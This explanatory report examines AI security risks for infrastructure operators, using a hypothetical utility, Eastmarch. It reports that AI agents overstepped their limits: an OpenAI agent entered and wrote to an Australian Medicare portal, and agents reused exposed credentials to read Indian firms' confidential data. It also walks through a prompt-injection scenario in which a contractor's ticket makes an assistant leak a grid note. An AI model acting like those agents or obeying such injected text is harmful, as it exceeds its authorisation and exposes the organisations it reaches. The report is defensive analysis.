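Salesloft's Drift is an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites and connect to their customer records, often in Salesforce. In August 2025, thieves used stolen Drift tokens to copy those records. According to Krebs on Security (2025), the thefts began by 8 August and lasted until at least 18 August. On 20 August, Salesloft announced a "security issue" and asked customers to reconnect Drift and Salesforce, but did not say that tokens had been stolen. Google reported the token theft on 26 August.

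Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration* reports that a Google analyst estimated over 700 organisations may have been affected. The thieves took support cases and account details and looked for more credentials, including keys to Amazon's cloud. ThaiCERT's *UNC6395 Targets Salesloft in Drift OAuth Token Theft Campaign* (2025) adds that they deleted records of their queries to make detection harder.

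Google found no flaw in Salesforce itself. The thieves needed only the tokens and did not have to manipulate the chatbot's language model. A thief who stole the assistant's credentials for Eastmarch's maintenance system would have a similar advantage.

The Amazon Q case came closer to an attack on an AI system. Amazon Q is a coding assistant, and its extension for the code editor VS Code had over 964,000 installations, according to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025). In July 2025, an outsider added instructions for the assistant to wipe data, and Amazon published them in an official update on 17 July. *Amazon AI coding agent hacked to inject data wiping commands* (2025) reports that Amazon did not know about this until security researchers reported the problem on 23 July. Amazon released a clean version the next day.

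AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) attributes the incident to an access token with excessive permissions. The malicious code got past Amazon's release process, but the company says the attacker's syntax error kept it from running and changing anything on customers' systems.

Attackers also use AI against ordinary systems, which is different from attacking AI systems. MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the October release notes for its ATT&CK catalogue of real attacks, lists an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. Counts of "AI incidents" often include both kinds of attack.

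### Agents that exceeded their task

The Australian and Indian incidents of 2026 show what exposed credentials and weak detection can lead to. They were not adversarial attacks, because nobody directed the agents to break in.

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching public spending on health care gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI later told the government that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server, which means it could write to the server as well as read from it.

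The harm was small. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes the defence minister, Richard Marles, as saying that the portal held only aggregate figures, with no individual claims, bank details or medical histories. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records.

The delays were more serious, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) traces them through documents tabled in parliament.

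| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI e-mails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff first see the e-mail, which went to an inbox for tips from the public | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
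| 24 September | Australia announces the breach | 97 |

The government's systems never detected the access. OpenAI found it only in a review of billions of agent runs, which it began after its agents' July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Marles called the agent's contacts with three other Australian government sites "entirely normal". But according to the later timeline, the agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from one of them, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, so "normal" seems to describe the outcome better than the attempt.

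On 15 October 2026, CERT-In, the Indian government's cybersecurity agency, disclosed similar cases. AI developers had told it that their agents had reached live systems of Indian organisations during research and evaluation. The agents read business records, including personal data and confidential material. They used credentials left in configuration files and public code repositories, and cloud accounts with excessive permissions. None of the organisations noticed, according to *AI agents access confidential data, India's cybersecurity agency issues 'critical' alert* in The New Indian Express. Agents also found and reused the same exposed credential in separate operations, which suggests nobody had replaced it in between.

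CERT-In did not name the victims or developers, or say how many organisations or records were affected. An unnamed senior official told The Indian Express that the models came from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that most victims were in IT and financial services. One victim was an IT company in Noida that did work for an American firm. Neither developer replied to the newspaper. The official also said that the developers had alerted the government in time to limit the damage, but outsiders cannot check this without the dates of the breaches.

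India requires organisations to report an incident within six hours of noticing it, as NDTV's *AI Agents Accessed Indian Firms' Data Without Permission, Government Says* notes. The deadline does not help if the affected organisation never detects the incident.

### What breach surveys measure

In the 2026 edition of IBM's annual study of data breaches, 21 percent of the organisations surveyed reported a security incident involving an AI model or application, up from 13 percent in 2025.

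These are shares of organisations that had suffered a breach. The 2026 study covers 602 of them, with breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. If one organisation in ten had a breach in a given year, for example, 21 percent of those would be about 2 percent of all organisations. The title of IBM's press release (2025) gave the earlier figure simply as "13% of organizations", which makes the problem look far more common than the study can show.

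Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026) sets out other limits. The Ponemon Institute, which did the research for IBM, chose the sample by judgement, so nobody can calculate a margin of error. The sample changes every year, and the answers about AI governance are self-reported. IBM also sells security products that the findings favour.

Compromised connections to other software and badly configured cloud services were the most common types of AI incident, at 27 percent each. Of the organisations with an AI-related breach, 92 percent lacked proper access controls for AI. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) concludes that many of these breaches came from weaknesses in the wider computing environment rather than flaws in a particular model.

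Model inversion was the most expensive type, at an average of $6.07 million, followed by prompt injection at $5.89 million. The inversion figure rests on few cases. Twenty-one percent of 602 organisations is about 126. If IBM calculated the share for each type from those 126, at most about 34 reported inversion, since no type exceeded 27 percent. It is also unclear how they detected it, because an attacker who infers a training record from a model's answers may leave only ordinary-looking questions behind.

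A quarter of organisations that suffered a malicious attack said the attackers had used AI, and 62 percent of such attacks hit critical infrastructure sectors. The largest category, at 45 percent, was deepfakes and impersonation. These attacks, such as a fake call from a manager, can work even if the victim uses no AI system, so the figures are not direct evidence of attacks on AI systems in infrastructure.

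The share reporting incidents with shadow AI rose from 20 to 43 percent. Better detection is an unlikely explanation, because the share running regular audits for unapproved AI fell from 34 to 29 percent. Staff are probably using more unapproved tools, although the change in the sample could account for some of the increase.

### What incident databases contain

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that collects news articles about AI incidents and hazards. An entry does not necessarily mean that an incident occurred. OECD's *Indian Government Urges Banks to Prepare for AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026) records a meeting between ministers and banks, and its summary states that no incident had occurred. OECD's *India's CERT-In Issues High-Severity Warning on AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026) also concerns a warning. The number of entries therefore partly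 reflects how much journalists write about AI, and attacks that no journalist hears of cannot appear.

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems that includes case studies. It had 15 case studies in October 2021 (MITRE, 2021) and 33 in the autumn of 2025. EC-Council, which certifies security professionals, gives a more recent total of 57 and calls them all "real-world".

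ATLAS covers research as well as crime. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) introduced a grade for the evidence behind each technique, and the grade "feasible" means only that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. The growth in case studies doesn't measure growth in attacks, because the Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026), which works on ATLAS, has made it easier to submit cases and moved the catalogue to monthly releases. Both changes would increase the total even if attackers did nothing new.

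### Rare or unnoticed?

None of the named incidents above involved poisoned training data, model inversion or sensor readings falsified to deceive a model. Carlini and colleagues also found no sign of poisoning through expired domains. IBM's respondents reported inversion, evasion and poisoning, but they are anonymous and come from 17 industries, so their answers do not confirm any such attack on infrastructure.

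Attackers may have easier options. The Drift thieves reached hundreds of organisations with stolen tokens. CERT-In found conventional lapses behind every agent incident it observed, including a criminal campaign in which AI tools cut the time between first access and final damage from days to hours. Cyprus Mail lists large Australian breaches since 2022, including one in July 2026 that exposed card and bank details of about 900,000 customers of Origin Energy, the country's largest electricity and gas provider. A thief who can copy records in bulk has little reason to extract them from a model a few at a time. Similarly, an intruder who can falsify sensor data can often do damage directly.

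The other possibility is that such attacks happen and nobody finds or reports them. Suppose each attack has an independent probability d of becoming a confirmed public case. The probability that N attacks produce no public case is

P = (1 − d)ᴺ

If the chance d that an attack becomes a public case is 50 percent, five attacks would produce at least one public case 97 percent of the time, so an empty record would be good evidence that attacks are rare. If d is 1 percent, even 100 attacks would leave no public case 37 percent of the time.

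There are reasons to think d is low. The victims in Australia and India missed ordinary intrusions, which existing security tools are meant to catch, and a backdoor or a slow poisoning would be harder to spot. The public knows about those intrusions because the developers searched their records of what their agents did and disclosed the results, which a criminal would not do. Many organisations also can't tell whether their AI systems are secure. In IBM's 2025 study, 13 percent of organisations reported a breach of an AI system and another 8 percent did not know whether they had suffered one, according to The Standard CIO (2025).

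The probability also depends on what the attacker wants. A blackout or a contaminated water supply would lead to an investigation, so the lack of confirmed cases is fairly good evidence that attacks on AI systems have seldom caused damage on that scale. It is weaker evidence that they have seldom caused smaller failures, which an operator might blame on a faulty sensor or a bad forecast, and it is no evidence against the presence of a backdoor whose trigger has not yet appeared.

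The lack of recorded cases is hardly evidence that theft through a model's answers doesn't happen. If somebody extracted the Alder note from Eastmarch's assistant, the only trace might be a few hundred questions in the vendor's logs, and nobody at Eastmarch would have a reason to request those logs.

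## Where general cybersecurity practice holds and where it fails

Suppose Eastmarch Transmission's security team assesses the forecasting model and the assistant using its standard procedure for approving software, then assesses them again with additional questions about AI. If both assessments led to the same decisions, Eastmarch would not need AI-specific risk management.

### The conventional assessment

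The team checks ten common controls, each of which relies on an assumption about the system it protects. Segmentation divides a network so that an intruder in one part can't easily reach the rest. Patching replaces faulty code with a corrected version, and customers use vulnerability tracking to learn which versions need patching. In a penetration test, experts attack a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses.

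| Control | Assumption behind it | Do Eastmarch's AI systems meet it? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | A program shows people only what they have permission to see | Only if the assistant checks the permissions of everyone who will read its output | Missed: the assistant copies a topology note into a work order that a contractor can read |
| Encryption | Anyone who holds the key will handle the data properly | Mostly, though the vendor's server has to decrypt the text before the model can process it | Caught: a thief who intercepts a question on its way to the vendor can't read it |
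| Segmentation | Harm travels over network connections | Yes for commands, no for bad advice | Caught: an intruder in the assistant can't operate a circuit breaker |
| Integrity hashes | The original data was correct | Not always | Missed: a meter sends a false figure from a tampered sensor |
| Input validation | The designers can specify which inputs are acceptable | Partly for numbers, hardly at all for text | Caught: the weather feed reports 400 °C |
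| Patching | The supplier can find the fault and correct it | Yes for the surrounding software, rarely for a model's weights | Missed: a downloaded model contains a backdoor |
| Vulnerability tracking | Many customers run the same version | Yes for software libraries, no for a model that Eastmarch retrains itself | Caught: the library that loads model files has a known flaw |
| Penetration testing | The system will behave next month as it did in the test | No, because outputs vary and models change | Missed: an injection fails during the test and works later |
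| Logging | The log shows who caused each action | Only if it also records what the model read | Missed: the log attributes a leak to the engineer who asked for an inspection |
| Incident response | Staff can isolate the faulty part and restore a clean copy | Not if they don't know when the data became false | Missed: every backup of the forecasting model dates from after the poisoning began |

Much of what surrounds the two models is ordinary software, such as servers, databases and login pages. The ten controls protect these parts as well as they protect anything else at Eastmarch, but they fall short in protecting the models and the data the models process.

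Input validation catches only some of the bad data sent to the forecasting model. A program can reject a temperature of 400 °C because no weather produces it, but a reading that is five degrees too high passes because it is still plausible. Nobody can define an allowed range for the text that goes into the assistant.

Patching requires finding the faulty lines of code, but a model's weights contain no code. Musser, Lohn and colleagues (2023) point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* that fixing a model may require expensive retraining, worsen its normal performance, or be infeasible. Developers may therefore be more likely to keep models in service despite known weaknesses.

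A penetration test is valid only for the model version the testers attacked. Eastmarch retrains its forecasting model every month, so an annual test covers one version out of 12. Musser and colleagues note that when models change this often, attacks and fixes may not carry over from one version to the next. This can help Eastmarch, since an attack developed in March may fail in April, but a clean test result also goes out of date quickly.

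Logs and incident procedures fail for a related reason. When the contractor's ticket makes the assistant copy the Alder note into an inspection order, the maintenance system records that the assistant's account created the order at an engineer's request. That record is accurate, but it would lead investigators to the engineer instead of the contractor. Even if they identified the contractor, the usual response would be to close the contractor's account and check the servers for malicious software. The ticket would still be in the search index, and the assistant could retrieve it the next time someone asked about Alder. Thapa and colleagues argue that responders need to treat prompts, retrieval sources, tool permissions and the model as possible parts of an incident. They should be able to quarantine a suspect document or model as they would an infected laptop.

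### The second assessment

The team now asks further questions. Who can write anything that a model will use, and what might the model do as a result? Could users get information from the model that they aren't allowed to access? If data is authentic but false, how would Eastmarch find out? Which earlier version of the model could the company restore, and how does it know that version is clean?

Like many companies, Eastmarch scores each risk by multiplying its likelihood, from 1 to 5, by its impact, also from 1 to 5.

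| Risk | First score | Second score | What Eastmarch decides after the second assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief copies documents with a stolen password or token | 4 × 4 = 16 | 4 × 4 = 16 | Shorten the life of tokens, as already planned |
| A contractor's ticket makes the assistant leak a topology note | Not listed | 3 × 4 = 12 | Replace free text in inspection orders with an asset number and a standard task |
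| A forged advisory gives a wrong temperature limit | Not listed | 2 × 5 = 10 | Compare every new limit with the manual |
| An attacker uses an unpatched flaw in the vendor's website | 3 × 3 = 9 | 3 × 3 = 9 | Require prompt patching, as already planned |
| A fine-tuned assistant reproduces topology notes | Not listed | 2 × 4 = 8 | Turn down the vendor's offer of fine-tuning |
| False readings slowly distort the forecasts | 1 × 3 = 3 | 2 × 3 = 6 | Test each new model on readings that engineers have verified |
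| An intruder crosses from the office network into OT | 1 × 5 = 5 | 1 × 5 = 5 | Keep the existing separation |
| An outsider works out that a substation was in the training data | Not listed | 2 × 1 = 2 | Accept the risk |

*All scores are illustrative.*

The stolen password is still the top risk. But if Eastmarch has money for new work on only three risks, the contractor's ticket and the forged advisory now rank above the flaw in the vendor's website and the intrusion into OT. The score for slow poisoning doubles because the team had assumed that hashes would catch false readings.

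Declining the fine-tuning costs almost nothing, so it doesn't compete for budget. Without the second assessment, the team would have had no reason to decline, since the vendor encrypts its training files and restricts who can open them. The additional questions also save money. If someone who has read about membership inference wants to protect the list of substations in the training data, the team can now explain why that would be a waste.

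The weak point in this exercise is the likelihood column. Rating the likelihood of a malicious ticket at 1 gives the risk a score of 4 and drops it to second from last, while a rating of 4 ties it for first place. Eastmarch has no record of such attacks on which to base the rating.

### Federal assessments without likelihoods

American federal agencies ran into the same difficulty when they assessed AI risks for whole sectors. An executive order of October 2023 gave nine agencies 90 days to evaluate the risks of AI in the infrastructure they oversee. They produced 17 assessments, covering all 16 official sectors and one subsector. In *DHS Needs to Improve Risk Assessment Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (2024), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, compared the assessments with six basic steps of risk assessment.

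| Step | Assessments that completed it, out of 17 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Document the method | 15 | Two were incomplete |
| Identify uses of AI | 17 | None |
| Identify potential risks | 0 | All but one left out likelihood |
| Evaluate the level of risk | 0 | None measured both likelihood and impact |
| Identify ways to reduce risk | 16 | One did not address this step |
| Match these measures to the risks | 0 | Ten did not address this step |

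So the agencies could list the uses of AI in their sectors and measures that might help protect it, but they could not say which risks mattered most. A grid company reading such an assessment would find sensible precautions but no guidance on where to start.

The agencies blamed the short deadline, the pace of change and the lack of data. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had also given them a template that left out likelihoods. GAO recommended that DHS quickly improve its guidance and template. That would fix the omission in the template but not the lack of data, which CISA officials said might continue. If likelihoods are required, officials will supply them whether or not they have evidence. GAO might not detect this, because it checked whether each assessment contained the required elements. GAO also withheld the names of the sectors, so outsiders can't tell how well the energy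 assessment did.

DHS agreed with the recommendation. It had already issued a fuller template in August 2024, but GAO found that this still did not fully cover likelihood. DHS promised further guidance by the end of March 2025. That month, President Trump ordered a review of infrastructure policy. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Trump EO Aims to Streamline Critical Infrastructure Resilience*, the review covers the 2024 memorandum that sets out the sectors and the agencies responsible for them. DHS paused its work under that memorandum. In February 2026, GAO still listed its recommendation as open, with an estimated completion date of 31 March 2027, two years later than first promised.

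*Cyber Strategy at the AI Frontier* (2026), the law firm Sidley's summary of a later executive order on AI and security, interprets the order as a sign that officials want to coordinate more closely with infrastructure operators and leading AI developers. But coordination does not by itself give operators an estimate of how likely an attack is.

### The case for AI-specific additions

Security teams have dealt with malicious input for decades, so they may reasonably ask why prompt injection needs special treatment. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), answered that question in December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*.

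Programs use SQL, a language, to send commands to databases. Suppose a website lets visitors look up tickets by station name. Carelessly written code might insert whatever a visitor types directly into an SQL command. A visitor could then type SQL instead of a name and change what the command does, for example to make it return every record in the database.

Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query, in which the program sends the database a fixed command with a placeholder and sends the visitor's text separately. The text can't change the command, so the database can only search for a station with that name. This works without needing a filter to detect the attack.

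A language model has no separate channel for data. Developers can mark text as data or train the model to ignore commands in it, but David C argues that they are trying to add a distinction the underlying technology lacks. He therefore thinks there is a good chance nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as programmers fixed SQL injection.

He also warns against filters that block known phrases. If an injected sentence contains ten words that each have five acceptable variants, the attacker can write it in 5¹⁰ ways, or nearly 9.8 million, before changing its structure or language. He advises buyers to be wary of any product that claims to stop prompt injection, and to prefer suppliers who can explain how their product reduces the risk.

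David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". He argues that programmers can correct a classic confused deputy, a program that misuses its privileges, but can only limit the damage from a language model. Designers should assume that an attacker can use any tool the model can use. If an organisation can't accept the remaining risk, it may have to do the job without a language model.

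This blog post argues from how the technology works and reports no measurements. Its pessimism also applies to the model, not to everything built around it. Designs such as CaMeL keep commands and data apart in ordinary code outside the model, and David C recommends work of this kind. Although the problem he describes is specific to AI, most of his remedies are conventional access control. For example, he passes on the rule that when a model processes text from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's level. At Eastmarch, the assistant would lose access to topology notes as soon as it read a contractor's ticket. This would prevent the theft of the Alder note, but engineers could no longer ask a question that needed both documents.

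He also recommends logging the model's tool calls and its full input and output. An attacker usually needs several attempts to refine an injection, so a series of failed tool calls may give early warning. The drawback for Eastmarch is that full logs hold yet another copy of any topology note the assistant retrieves.

Prompt injection is the clearest reason for additional controls, but there are others. Code review does not reveal a backdoor in a trained model, and validation filters do not catch false readings that look plausible.

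Permissions that are each correct can also combine to allow a leak. Contractors may file tickets, the engineer may read the Alder note, the assistant may open inspection orders, and the contractor may read those orders. An auditor who checked these four permissions one at a time would approve them all, and the note would still reach the contractor. Conventional audits can find some of these combinations, but only if someone knows that text in a ticket can influence what the assistant writes in an order.

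### The case against a separate regime

Sceptics can point out that ordinary failures, such as stolen tokens and exposed credentials, cause most of the known harm. Apruzzese and colleagues argued in 2022 that real attackers seldom need machine-learning methods, and incidents since then have mostly fit that view.

Academic research may also give a distorted picture of the threat. Musser and colleagues wrote in 2023 that most attacks on AI had taken place in research settings. They added that researchers concentrated on a few types of attack and often made unrealistic assumptions, such as that an attacker can change individual pixels in an image. A security manager who ranked attacks by how many papers covered them could therefore prepare for the wrong ones.

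Additional controls also take staff away from other work. Suppose ordinary intrusions cost Eastmarch an average of $2 million a year and attacks on its AI systems cost $200,000. If a hundred hours of work could reduce either the cost of intrusions by 5 percent or the cost of AI attacks by 20 percent, spending those hours on ordinary security would save $100,000 a year, while spending them on AI security would save $40,000.

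| Where the 100 hours go | Expected annual loss | Reduction | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary security | $2,000,000 | 5% | $100,000 |
| AI security | $200,000 | 20% | $40,000 |

*All figures are illustrative.*

Eastmarch saves more by spending the time on passwords and patches, even though work on AI security is four times as effective in percentage terms.

A separate regime can also leave nobody in charge. If a thief uses a stolen password to question the assistant about Alder, the security team might treat the case as AI misuse and the AI team might treat it as password theft. Thapa and colleagues, who favour AI-specific measures, acknowledge that it can be unclear who approves a model update or reports an incident. Operators already have to reconcile rules on cybersecurity, safety, privacy, purchasing and AI, which use different terms and require different evidence.

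These are good reasons to fix passwords first and avoid a second bureaucracy, but weaker reasons to leave out the AI questions altogether. In the cost example, the two uses of time would be equally valuable if attacks on AI cost $500,000 a year instead of $200,000, and nobody can estimate that loss precisely enough to know which figure is right. Some additions are also quick to make. Replacing a text box with an asset number might take a programmer a day.

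The claim that attackers don't need machine-learning methods is a strong argument for spending little on defences against attacks that require gradients or hundreds of reference models, but it doesn't justify neglecting prompt injection. A contractor can carry out prompt injection by hiding a paragraph in a ticket. It requires only the ability to write a persuasive sentence, so the people who now send phishing e-mails can do it too.

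### Extending existing processes

Musser and colleagues take a position between these two. Their report came out of a July 2022 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and a Stanford programme on cyber policy. The participants, who included security staff, researchers, lawyers and officials, agreed that AI flaws differ from ordinary software flaws, but did not think the differences were large enough to justify a separate set of processes. They preferred to cover AI flaws in organisations' existing risk management and to adapt cybersecurity law to cover AI security.

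One difference they discussed is that people often disagree about what counts as a flaw. If a face-recognition system fails to identify someone wearing sunglasses, the person may have worn them to evade the system or for an ordinary reason. Eastmarch would face a similar question if a factory changed its working hours to look like a smaller customer. The forecast would be wrong, even though the meter readings were true and nobody had broken in.

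The workshop considered the main tools for managing software flaws. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives every publicly disclosed flaw its own identifier, and the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) helps organisations decide which flaws are most urgent. Researchers have an established process for warning a supplier before they publish a flaw. Participants believed these tools were probably broad enough for many types of AI flaw, provided that security staff worked with machine-learning specialists. They cautioned employers against assigning AI security to an existing team without extra training and resources.

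Progress on a public record of AI flaws has been slow. Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, examined the AI Vulnerability Database, a volunteer project with a similar purpose to CVE. It listed 40 vulnerabilities, all from 2022 and 2023, and ten reports, two of them from 2025. One of the 2025 reports describes a model that rated the same neutral sentence about a film differently depending on the country it named. This is a real fault, but the report would be of little use to a utility searching the database for security flaws. The project also does not yet cover flaws that arise in deployment, where most of the assistant's problems would appear.

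The AI Incident Database listed 1,366 incidents by March 2026, but it records harm of every kind, including accidents with self-driving cars. Krawczyk and colleagues discuss how defenders could recognise a harmful model by its similarity to known harmful models. An ordinary malware scanner can compare a file's hash with a list of known threats, but even a little further training changes a model's hash, and a backdoor may survive that training.

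Musser and colleagues advised against new laws to punish attacks on AI. Many provisions of the main American anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, apply only if someone accesses a computer without authorisation. A contractor with permission to file tickets might argue that their access was authorised. However, another provision prohibits causing damage without authorisation, and the researchers thought that malicious attacks were probably already illegal under other laws. They feared that a law against "AI hacking" would be too broad.

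For similar reasons, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) recommends borrowing from cybersecurity. At the time, security teams could choose from about 1,000 detailed controls in a standard American catalogue, but AI had no equivalent. The paper recommends a comparable catalogue for AI and several layers of defence, so that the failure of one layer would not be a disaster.

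One example of layered defence is a 1961 accident in which a bomber broke up over North Carolina and released two nuclear bombs. One bomb began its detonation sequence. The break-up and the fall disabled three of its four safety mechanisms, and only the fourth, a low-voltage switch, prevented an explosion.

The accident also shows that several layers can fail for the same reason. If Eastmarch protects its assistant with a filter that is also a language model, one well-worded ticket might get past both. In the public competition described earlier, many injections that worked against the most resistant model also worked against others. A permission check in ordinary code doesn't share this weakness, so it adds more protection than a second filter of the same type.

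The middle position suits Eastmarch well, since the second assessment used the same scoring system and risk list as the first. But the workshop took place before ChatGPT appeared, and its report focuses on models that classify or predict. It is little help to an operator with an agent that reads strangers' messages and opens work orders. The advice to extend existing processes still holds, although operators now have more to add than the participants could have known.

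### Controls that must work without a shutdown

A security control that is sound in principle may be impossible to use in a control room. Thapa and colleagues of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, examined this problem in their August 2026 review. They searched for work published between January 2015 and January 2026, including government and industry reports, and kept 226 of the 250 items they screened. They coded these against 50 questions, ten for each of five aspects of risk.

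| Aspect of risk | Main question | Sources |
|---|---|---|
| Capability emergence | What new abilities does AI give attackers and defenders? | 157 |
| Infiltration pathways | How can attackers get in through data, models and suppliers? | 65 |
| Cross-system propagation | How do failures spread between connected systems? | 23 |
| Control authority | Who or what is in control when a system is compromised or under stress? | 40 |
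| Response capacity | Can organisations detect a failure, respond and recover? | 35 |

Some sources count under more than one heading, and Thapa and colleagues stress that the numbers reflect what people have published, not how often anything happens. Even so, more than two-thirds of the sources deal with what AI lets attackers and defenders do, while fewer than one in six deal with whether an organisation could cope.

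The review's main finding is a mismatch between research and practice that goes beyond the difficulty of testing a system that has to keep running. Researchers typically assume a model they can inspect and an attacker whose abilities they have defined, while operators often can't see inside a vendor's model and may have old equipment that produces data in awkward formats. Eastmarch, for instance, has neither the weights nor the original training data of the assistant's model, so it could not use *GradSentry* to check for poisoned examples.

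Speed is another constraint, because some industrial systems have to respond within half a second. One source in the review suggests that such systems should use fast fixed rules and call on a language model only for selected cases. False alarms matter too, because an unnecessary shutdown can cut off customers. If a detector checks 10,000 readings a day and wrongly flags 1 percent of them, operators will get 100 false alarms a day and will soon stop looking at them.

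Thapa and colleagues therefore want researchers to measure the time from the start of an incident to its containment, whereas most studies measure a detector's accuracy. Suppose a detector at Eastmarch notices a suspicious series of work orders.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| The detector raises an alarm | 2 seconds |
| The alarm waits for somebody to read it | 40 minutes |
| An engineer decides that it is genuine | 15 minutes |
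| Eastmarch reaches the vendor, which disables the tool | 3 hours |

*All times are illustrative.*

A detector that worked in one second would make no practical difference. A switch that let Eastmarch's own staff disable the tool would save about three hours without any machine learning. A conventional assessment might well recommend such a switch, but only if the assessor knew that the assistant could open orders without a supervisor.

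The review has its own weaknesses. It kept 226 of 250 items, a high proportion that suggests the researchers had narrowed the field before they began counting. They chose the five aspects in advance and acknowledge that they may have overlooked risks that don't fit them. They also had to use judgement when coding the sources.

The evidence on operators' constraints is thinner than the evidence on attacks. The review quotes one or two example sources for each constraint, and says that practitioner and policy documents describe many of these constraints better than experiments do. The constraints are believable, but the review did not test how often they make a particular defence unusable. Eastmarch could find out for itself by running a new detector alongside the control room for a month, without letting it block anything, and counting the alarms.

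## What AI-specific guidance and law add

Government agencies intend most of their AI security guidance to add to an organisation's existing cybersecurity programme. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Top 10 artificial intelligence security actions*, for example, supplements the agency's general list for IT. Almost none of this guidance is binding. CISA and its partners state that every action under their principles for AI in OT is voluntary. The binding rules either cover a narrow group of AI systems or protect certain kinds of data without mentioning AI.

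### The main documents and their status

Cybersecurity agencies from several countries have jointly published four of the main documents, which cover data security, OT, agents and the use of tokens. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes most of the others. Its AI Risk Management Framework divides AI risk management into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), and its report AI 100-2 classifies attacks on AI.

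NIST is also adapting two of its general security publications. The Cybersecurity Framework lists results that any security programme should achieve, and *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI. NIST is also writing control overlays for SP 800-53, its catalogue of detailed security controls. Each overlay adds to and adjusts the catalogue for one kind of system, such as a single AI agent.

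Since an order of 29 September 2026, US agencies have used "super intelligence" (SI) in place of "AI", so the titles of documents and offices vary. NIST's project page for the draft Profile is now titled *Cyber SI Profile*.

| Document | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Joint sheet on AI data security | May 2025 | Published, voluntary |
| Joint principles for AI in OT | December 2025 | Published, voluntary |
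| Joint guidance on agents | May 2026 | Published, voluntary |
| Joint guidance on token consumption | October 2026 | Published, voluntary |
| AI Risk Management Framework | January 2023 | Published, voluntary; under revision in December 2025 |
| AI 100-2 | March 2025 | Published, voluntary |
| Cyber AI Profile | December 2025 | Preliminary draft; NIST was still reviewing comments in mid-November 2026 |
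| Control overlays for AI | None yet | In development in January 2026 |

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act is the main binding law on the security of AI systems. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate level. Where appropriate, they must include measures against data poisoning, tampered pre-trained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality.

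| Addition to ordinary practice | Duty for high-risk systems under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Inventory and ownership | Register infrastructure systems with national authorities |
| Data provenance | Document where training data came from |
| Limits on autonomy | Let people oversee, override and stop the system |
| Adversarial testing | Test the system and protect it against the attacks named in Article 15 |
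| Monitoring | Keep logs for at least six months |
| Fallback | Make the system robust, for example with backup or fail-safe plans |
| Incident response | Report a serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure within two days of learning of it |
| Supplier duties | Give customers instructions that cover the system's limits and security |

These duties were due to apply to infrastructure in August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law has postponed them until 2 December 2027.

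Even then, they would probably not cover either of Eastmarch's AI systems if the company operated in the EU. The Act's introductory text describes safety components as systems that directly protect people, property or the physical integrity of infrastructure, and gives water-pressure monitoring as an example. Eastmarch's forecasting model helps schedule generation, and its assistant answers questions and opens work orders. An AI system that disconnected overheating transformers would be much more likely to qualify. The theft of the Alder note would probably fall outside Article 15. However, the NIS2 Directive, the EU's general cybersecurity law for essential services, would still require Eastmarch to manage risks to its networks and from its suppliers.

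The United States has no equivalent federal law, so the rules depend on the sector and the type of data. Federal agencies must protect their information systems with controls from SP 800-53, whether or not those systems contain AI. Companies that run the high-voltage grid must follow Critical Infrastructure Protection standards or risk fines. One of these, CIP-011, protects information that could help someone break into the grid's control systems, and it still applies when an operator gives that information to an AI vendor. The Alder note describes the grid itself, not its control systems, so CIP-011 might not cover it. The HIPAA Security Rule requires hospitals and health insurers to protect electronic patient records, including those an AI supplier handles for them. None of these rules specifically requires an operator to test for poisoning or prompt injection.

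Voluntary guidance can become binding if a customer writes it into a contract. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) lists US procurement requirements among the reasons to expect more compliance demands and advises organisations to keep records of how they reduced their risks.

### Inventory and ownership

An operator may not know about every AI system it has, because some come built into other equipment. CISA asks operators to list the AI components in their OT systems and everything that relies on them. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend a register of agents in which each agent has its own cryptographic identity. The operator should regularly compare the register with the agents running on its systems and deny access to any agent not listed. Its policies should also state who owns the risk and who is legally accountable.

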